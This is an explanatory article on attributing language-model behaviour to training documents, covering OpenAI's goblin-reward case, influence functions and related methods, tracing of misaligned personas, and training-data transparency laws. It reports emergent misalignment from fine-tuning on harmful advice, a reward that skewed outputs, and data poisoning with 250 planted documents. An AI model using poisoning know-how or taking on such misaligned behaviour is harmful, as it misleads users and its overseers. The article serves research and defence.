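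Many researchers who study models' internals already use more than the weights. Barez and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability includes research on how models change during training and methods for tracing behaviour to training documents. Without the corpus, researchers can learn a fair amount about recent, narrow changes if the earlier version of the model is public. For anything older or more widespread, they have to guess which texts to use when examining the model, and the features their tools report may come from those texts.

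## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training documents

An investigator who has the training data doesn't have to guess which texts influenced a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

### A habit traced by counting words

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy". That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate per response was therefore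 about 78 times as high as under all the other settings:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78.$$

The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI then compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

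The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet the creatures also turned up without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread, and that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples can reinforce it: rewarded answers mention goblins, some of them become examples, and a model trained on the examples mentions goblins more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

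OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

There is good evidence that the reward contributed to the behaviour. The evidence that reusing answers contributed is more circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no training run that left out either the reward or the reused answers. The search worked partly because software can count the word "goblin", whereas no single word identifies sycophancy or a willingness to blackmail.

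### Estimating what one example changed

Researchers who can't search for a telltale word can try an influence function, which estimates how a measurement of the model would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $\theta$ is the trained weights, and $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on that example. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast this loss changes as each weight changes. $f$ is the measurement of interest, such as the probability of answering "Yes" to the question about bleach and vinegar, and $\nabla f$ is its gradient. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how its slopes change as the weights move. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a push on the weights into how far they would move before settling again. The symbol $\top$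 turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Each of the $n$ training examples counts for $1/n$ of the average loss, so deleting $z$ should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

The formula is easiest to check on a "model" with one weight, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$, the best weight is the mean, $\theta = 4$. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$. The curvature is 1. The measurement is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is also 1. Then

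$$\mathcal{I}(10) = -(1)(1)(-6) = 6, \qquad -\frac{\mathcal{I}(10)}{4} = -1.5.$$

The formula estimates that deleting the 10 would lower the mean from 4 to 2.5, but the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The estimate falls short because the formula is linear, while the mean falls faster as the 10 loses weight. The error is smaller for a smaller change. If the 10 counted for half as much as the other numbers, the estimate would be 3.25 and the true value 3.14. The error also shrinks with more data. When one of $n$ numbers is removed, the formula gives $(n-1)/n$ of the true change in the mean, which is 75% with four numbers and almost 100% with a million.

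Language models have plenty of examples, but they don't meet the formula's other assumptions. The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training ends with the weights at the bottom. In practice, the loss surface is far more complicated, and training stops before the weights reach a minimum.

### Shrinking the calculation

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) avoids computing the full matrix by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights,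 so its full Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total.

This let the team apply influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, which nobody had done before at that scale. They checked their estimates against a calculation that stays close to the finished weights, an easier test to pass than comparison with a model retrained from scratch. Because they studied pretrained models, they claimed only that a high-scoring passage helped make the model capable of a response. The score doesn't explain why the finished assistant gave that response over another.

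*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests how much further the computation can be reduced. In a tiny model with under two million weights, leaving the attention layers out of the calculation reduced the scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but it also lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, a loss the paper describes as acceptable.

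Storage is another problem. The gradient for one document has as many numbers as the model has weights. At two bytes a number, gradients from a 7-billion-weight model for all 3.87 billion documents in OLMo 3's pretraining mix would fill about 54 million terabytes. *TRAK* (2023), by Park and colleagues, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. If 4,096 numbers remain per document, the whole collection fits into about 32 terabytes. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the resulting scores as

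$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q.$$

In this formula, $z$ is the output to explain, $\phi(z)$ is its shortened gradient, and $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples. The middle term takes the place of the inverse Hessian. For each training example, $Q$ contains one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so an example the model predicts perfectly gets a score of zero.

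Park and colleagues tried the method on mT5, a multilingual Google model. They fine-tuned the model on short abstracts and picked out the facts it got right only afterwards. A good method should then retrieve the abstracts that state each fact. This is a sensible test of retrieval, but an abstract that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from.

### Searching for exact words

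Software can also search the corpus for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Ai2 that does this across trillions of tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, the system splits an answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It trims the runs so they don't split words and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. In their example, an answer about Celine Dion contains several such runs, including "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

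The system is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. Because the list is sorted, a search can discard half of the remaining positions at each step, so searching 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 43 steps.

A match proves that the words are in the corpus, which influence functions and similarity scores can't do, but it doesn't prove that the model learned them there. Cooper and colleagues found that short runs of words are often just predictable. And if 500 pages contain the same cleaning tip, the search finds all of them but doesn't show whether any one of them affected the model.

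Small changes in wording also make OLMoTrace worse at finding the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. It had an advantage on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs.

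### Following an example into the weights

These methods connect documents to outputs but leave out the network in between. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides an exact way to account for it.

At each training step, every example in the batch contributes part of the change in every weight. Eichin and colleagues multiply each contribution by how strongly the prediction depends on that weight, then add up the results over all of training. The total equals how much training changed the prediction, once they also count weight decay, a routine pull on the weights towards zero.

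Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and predicts $w^2$. A single training step moves $w$ from 1 to 3, and example A contributes 1.5 of this change and example B contributes 0.5. The slope of $w^2$ rises from 2 to 6 during the step, with an average of 4, so A accounts for $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ of the increase in the prediction and B for $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Together they account for the whole increase, from 1 to 9. Using only the starting slope of 2 would account for half of it.

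In a real network, the software has to estimate the average slope from points along each step. With 100 points, the method reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10, it matched only 74.8% of the answers from a small transformer trained on a form of arithmetic.

Eichin and colleagues tested the scores for weights by deleting the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of an image network's weights. The smaller network was about as accurate as one produced by an established method that retrains after each round of deletions, and its outputs stayed closer to the original network's. This result supports the scores for weights but is little evidence for or against the scores for training examples. The accounting also describes only the training run that took place. Without example A, every later step would have started from different weights, so A's share isn't the same as the effect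 of removing it.

The full set of scores has one entry for every combination of training step, weight, example and output, which is far too many to store for a large model. Researchers therefore have to sum the scores across some of these or use only some of the training steps. Eichin and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and found that attention in the middle layers became relatively more influential as pretraining went on.

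### Training text and a copying circuit

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the induction head, a model component already known to continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" once and later reaches "Dr", the head raises the probability of "Okafor". The researchers replaced $f$ in the influence function with a measure of how well the head does this, and included only the head's own weights in the calculation. The resulting score estimates how much each training passage helped the head to form.

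They then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights through the period when the heads appear. In some runs they repeated the highest-scoring passages, up to 10% of the total, which made the heads form sooner. In others they stopped the models from learning from those passages, which weakened or delayed the heads. Doing the same with random passages had almost no effect. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a long text improved or declined along with the heads.

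Few people would have guessed that the passages that mattered most included XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and strings of repeated nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg", which a quality filter would probably remove.

These passages affect how fast the head forms, but the researchers overstate their role by calling them necessary. Models with the passages blocked eventually reached about the same head scores as the others, and the heads still developed when the researchers blocked 95% of all passages during the critical period. Repetition in general, which is everywhere in text, causes the head to form.

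The scores were still useful for designing new data. The researchers took the 2,000 highest-scoring passages from the smallest model, had a language model describe their patterns, and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head scores by 10% to 16% in models of all four sizes. The researchers also traced OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but retraining those was too expensive, so they could only inspect the top passages.

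### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

Safety teams usually care more about traits such as malice than about circuits, but ordinary influence functions have a known weakness in tracing traits. They start from one particular answer and tend to find documents that share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which simple keyword search rivalled or beat influence-based methods at finding the source of facts.

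They replace the particular answer with a direction in the model's activity that represents the trait:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f_v(x)$ measures how far the model's activity on a test input $x$ moves along the direction $v$, such as a direction for "evil". In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest ranks to documents about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence found documents about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

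Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining the models on four fine-tuning sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half was misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty mathematics, depending on the set. They scored every example, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 without the highest-scoring ones. This lowered the models' evil scores, which a language model assigned by grading their answers from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on every set. Training on only the highest-scoring examples made the models more evil. With the insecure code set, it gave an evil score roughly ten times as high as the score of about 1 from training on the full set.

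A much faster version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the direction $v$. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian. The faster method did well when the training subject resembled the test questions, but on the faulty mathematics data it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

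It also worked on real data. Fine-tuning a base Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by people, raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. With only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest, the model also scored 67 on the conversation test, with an evil score of 0.8. (All these evil scores are low on a 100-point scale.)

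These results look much better than those in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, where attribution rankings mostly did no better than random selection. One likely reason is that half of each synthetic set was deliberately bad, so there was a large and distinct group of examples to find. Ordinary fine-tuning data may not contain such a group.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried something similar with refusal. They fitted a simple formula that uses 75 internal features of Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) to predict how likely it is to refuse a request, then measured how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the formula. Some examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to, and leaving those examples out of fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the formula is a rough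 guide to the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68%.

### From misaligned personas to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the web pages behind features similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Wang and colleagues hadn't traced that persona, which was behind GPT-4o's emergent misalignment, to particular pages.

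The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice about the same subjects, then compared the models' internal features. From the features that changed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment, such as sarcasm or manipulation. They then pushed the models' activity along each feature in turn and found that 25 could make the models give misaligned answers. Pushing along the strongest feature, in Google's Gemma 3, made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

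The team next took a million web pages, evenly divided among 24 topics, ran them through the models, and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated 23 of these features. The top pages included fan sites about fictional villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and sarcastic opinion posts about politics. Many of these pages weren't harmful in themselves.

Fine-tuning on these pages was a way to check whether they had taught the models the persona. If they had, the fine-tuning might bring it out. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers from Gemma 3 for each kind of text.

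| Fine-tuning text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Retrieved pages, tidied up and given a matching question | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from the retrieved pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, from random pages | 4.0% | Similar |

The human-written pages mostly damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Text that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same pages produced misalignment, and text written from random pages produced less than half as much. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment can't separate those two.

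Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. The four models' training corpora are secret, so the team took the pages from an open corpus used to train OLMo 3, and nobody knows whether the four models trained on them. A page can also activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. Testing whether such pages helped create the feature would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which the team couldn't afford.

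### Models built to be traced

Guide Labs tries to avoid searching a finished network by preparing for attribution during training. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues divided the training text into about 11 billion chunks and built an 808-gigabyte index that stores a compressed list of numbers summarising each chunk. To explain an output, the software converts the model's internal activity into the same kind of list and looks up the chunks with the most similar lists. When the team searched for 1,000 of the stored chunks, the right one was in the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

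That figure shows that the index works as a search engine, but not that the chunks it returns influenced the output. Madsen and colleagues call the method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". Steerling-8B can calculate each concept's exact contribution to a prediction, but for training data it only finds similar text.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, a joint project of Harvard and Guide Labs, go further. Their models build each prediction from a small number of prototypes, directions that training keeps close to groups of similar passages. The scores for the next token are

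$$\ell = Wr + \sum_{i} a_i\, W p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i \ge 0$ is how active it is, $W$ converts internal activity into a score for each token, and $r$ is whatever the prototypes don't capture. An engineer can see which prototypes favoured a word, read the passages nearest to them, and turn one off without retraining. The models have 130 million to 1.6 billion weights and came within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary models on average, or beat them.

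The design also makes influence functions faster to compute. Each passage uses only a few prototypes, so the software can store the passage's effect on them in advance. On a model with 124 million weights trained on simple children's stories, a query ran 470 times faster than with EK-FAC. The two methods' top-ranked passages overlapped substantially, though Ley and colleagues don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth.

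The method is fast because it leaves out most of the network. It calculates a passage's effect on the prototypes but not on the layers below them, which determine which prototypes become active. It could therefore miss a passage whose main effect is on those layers.

### Chance, cost and scattered causes

Ley and colleagues give an objection that applies to every estimate for a single document. Two training runs on the same data end in different models, so part of any measured effect may be noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting one cleaning-tip page lowers the probability of "Yes" by 0.01 on average, while chance moves it by about 0.05 from run to run. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, one needs $m$ runs with the page and $m$ without it, where

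$$2 \times 0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}} = 0.01, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m = 200.$$

Four hundred training runs are feasible for a toy network but not for a large language model. So an influence score for a single page, calculated from one finished model, is very hard to check for the large models where people most want to use it.

At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring alone would take about 142 years for one question across OLMo 3's pretraining documents using influence functions, or seven years using their shortcut. Many machines can share the work, but frontier models have larger corpora and more weights, so scoring their documents would take more computation. The million pages in the persona study amount to about one in 3,900 of OLMo 3's documents.

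Researchers could save money by tracing a small model and applying the result to a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* argues that training data affects small and large models in consistent ways. Chen, Luo and Pan found that text designed using their smallest model worked better on a model eleven times its size than text designed using the larger model. However, Grosse and colleagues found that influence patterns vary significantly with model size, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized assistant. Researchers also can't use a small model to trace an ability that only the large model has.

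Some behaviours cannot be traced to a small set of documents, however good the method. The induction heads that formed without 95% of the passages are a clear example, and a political slant spread over millions of ordinary opinions is probably another. For such behaviours, it makes more sense to score kinds of text than single documents. Kowal and colleagues tried this by grouping examples by the internal features they activate and removing whole groups. Using Concept Influence again changed the evil trait more than using ordinary influence functions did.

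Methods that rely on similarity have a further problem, because a document can cause a behaviour without resembling it. If a student model learned a preference for owls from lists of numbers, a similarity search based on its answers about owls would return pages about owls rather than the lists that caused the preference.

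## Who can examine the training data

The developers of the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for the sources of misaligned personas in a corpus that the models may never have been trained on. Most outside researchers have the same problem, and how serious it is depends on what the developer releases.

### Three degrees of openness

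The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data along with the weights. Ai2 did this with OLMo 3, and a Swiss public consortium did it with Apertus. Open-weight models, such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1, come without their training data. With a closed model, such as Claude or Gemini, outsiders can do little more than send questions and read the answers.

| What an outsider can do | Fully open | Open-weight | Closed |
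|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure or edit its internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train it further | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer sells this as a service |
| Search the corpus for a document | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain without chosen documents | Yes, with enough computing power | No | No |

Models that people call open usually belong in the middle column. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

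*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Five questions cover the training data's size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the company describes it well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Another twelve cover how the company acquired the data.

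| Company and model | Weights | Data properties | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 40% | 58% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 20% | 33% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 20% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 20% | 17% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 0% | 92% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0% | 33% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 0% | 25% |
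| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 0% | 17% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 0% | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | | 15% | 31% |

Without IBM, the average for data properties would be 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their models' weights but disclosed very little about the training text. Each earned a single point, for stating how much data it used. No company disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from training on the same questions.

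In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 questions fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from stricter marking, since 55 of the questions were new. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The index leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, and the models it scored date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

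### What documentation records

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who build a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. For example, they might warn that a collection of medical questions came from one country's exams.

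Ai2's account of OLMo 3 covers billions of web pages in much the same way, and readers can check it against the data. Commercial developers more often publish a model card or a technical report. Wan and colleagues found that these generally omit even essential facts about the model itself.

Even a list of contents may not be enough. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind their datasets stay hidden. For example, "filtered web pages" would accurately describe most of OLMo 3's corpus, but would leave out the fact that the filter learned what a good page looks like largely from chatbot conversations.

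### What a European summary would reveal

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that put general-purpose models, including open ones, on the European market to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form, which covers every stage of training. The summary's main purpose is to help people, such as an author who suspects that a model learned from her books, exercise their legal rights. The notice also mentions researchers who want to assess a model's limitations and risks.

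*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five published training data summaries. Apertus's summary got straight A's, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. A summary that meets the requirements, as Apertus's does, identifies the main public datasets, describes their languages and explains how the developer handled publishers' opt-outs. It doesn't show whether a particular page was in the corpus or how often a claim appears. For Apertus, an investigator can check both in the data itself.

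If Ai2 had kept OLMo 3's training data secret, outsiders could examine only the summary it would have to publish. The table shows what that summary would contain if Ai2 had filled in only the required fields.

| Subject | What Ai2 would have to publish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" | The real figure, about 6 trillion |
| Public datasets | Names and links for those that supply over 3% of the public text, and the general approach to selecting from them | The share of each, and the names of small ones such as Wikipedia |
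| Common Crawl | The same, because it counts as a public dataset | Which websites the pages came from |
| Text written by other models | The names of those models, such as DeepSeek R1 | The answers they wrote |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content, and respect for opt-outs | How the classifier defined quality |

A company that runs its own web crawler must reveal more about the websites it scraped, by listing the top 10% of domains by amount of text. An investigator could check this list for state news outlets or the Pravda network's sites, but a small site could fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted site.

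The names of other models are probably the most useful part for safety research, since a model trained on another's answers may pick up that other model's traits. The form also covers whether a company trained on its users' conversations. However, a summary like this would not reveal 250 planted documents. It also would not reveal a reward that happens to favour goblins, because the form has no field for what a scoring rule rewards.

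The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025. The Office may check that a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

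In March 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians for use" to post documentation about their training data on their websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The documentation must cover the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The statute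 also requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose, which comes closer to the rationales that Orr wants disclosed.

The law requires only a high-level summary. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

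xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that forcing their disclosure is unconstitutional. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. As PPC Land explains, xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish qualifies as a trade secret, and its argument was too abstract.

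The refusal leaves open whether a more specific claim could succeed. xAI has appealed and also argues that the law violates its right to free speech. Popular AI reports that the company asked the appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse the decision, and that the court had published no ruling by 28 November.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. They note that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the data. This example is a strong argument for access to data but a much weaker one for AB 2013, because a general description of the dataset would probably not have mentioned the material, which researchers found only by inspecting the contents. The law could still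 give researchers a reason to ask for access. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of the law. The brief argues that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

### Why developers withhold data

Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing an exact recipe. Ai2 ran 80 trials to choose OLMo 3's mathematics data, and a competitor who reads the result can skip them. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to naming broad sources. IBM answered every question about its data, which shows that a commercial developer can, but it said its model cost about $10 million to build, and frontier companies have far more to lose.

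Wan and colleagues say that current copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from being open about their training data, and they note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. If a company disclosed a list of pirated books it had used, the list would help future plaintiffs. Secrecy protects the company more than the public, and it protects the company only partly, because people can identify some of the training data when a model reproduces a memorised novel.

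Privacy is a stronger objection. A corpus can contain phone numbers and medical details that people never meant to spread, and anyone could copy them from a published dataset. This is a reason not to put everything online, but a much weaker reason to prevent a few people from inspecting the data under supervision.

Openness can also help attackers. Graf and colleagues could estimate how much planted text would get through OLMo 3's filters because Ai2 had published the filters, and an attacker could run the same test. The test also showed defenders where the filters fail. Secrecy makes most sense for dangerous text that a developer has removed. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle for someone who wants to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge, and publishing the removed documents would supply that data.

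Security doesn't justify withholding all information, however. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google keep some information private for security reasons but disclose how they protect their weights from theft. They think companies can describe such measures in general terms with little or no loss of security.

### Access without publication

Most of these objections don't rule out vetted auditors, who would examine a corpus on the developer's premises or computers and publish only their findings. Regulators already get some information that the public doesn't. In 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office completed a review of ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that all ten have made or promised improvements, and that the regulator criticised vague statements, such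 as that training data "may incidentally include personal data". The faults listed in the article concern legal assessments and privacy notices, so the review reveals little about what is in the corpora.

An auditor with full access would still have trouble finding a few bad documents. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden in a corpus the size of OLMo 3's, with 3.87 billion documents, and the auditor examines a random million. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is

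$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{3.87\times 10^{9}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 6\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document by random sampling, an auditor would need to examine about 46 million documents and be able to recognise a poisoned one on sight. Random sampling works much better for estimating common properties, such as the share of text that leans left.

A developer could let auditors search its corpus without downloading it, which would suit auditors who know what to look for. The developer would run a service that reports how often a phrase occurs, as Ai2's tools already do for open corpora. Researchers could then count the documents that support a rare fact. Merullo and colleagues estimated such counts from a model's internal activity and were often wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the service also returned passages, someone could piece together private or copyrighted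 text through repeated searches, so the service would need to limit both passages and searches. Searching for phrases would also miss paraphrases, and auditors would have to trust that the developer had loaded the whole corpus.

Signed records of origin can help with that kind of trust. To make one, a publisher computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature.

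Official guidance recommends this technique for protecting data from tampering. The NSA published *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025, jointly with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it focuses on risks from data suppliers, deliberately poisoned data and data drift, in which a system's inputs gradually diverge from the data it learned from. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures, records of where data came from and trusted computing infrastructure among its recommendations. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidance, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure to review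 it.

A signature shows only that nobody changed the file after the publisher signed it. If an attacker adds false text to a Wikipedia article before the publisher copies the site and signs the copy, the signature is still valid.

Signatures could also make audits more reliable. If a developer gave a regulator a signed hash of its corpus before training, an auditor could later confirm that the developer was showing the same files. The hash wouldn't prove that the model was trained on those files and no others. For an auditor to check that, the developer would have to save versions of the model during training and let the auditor repeat some of the training steps between them.
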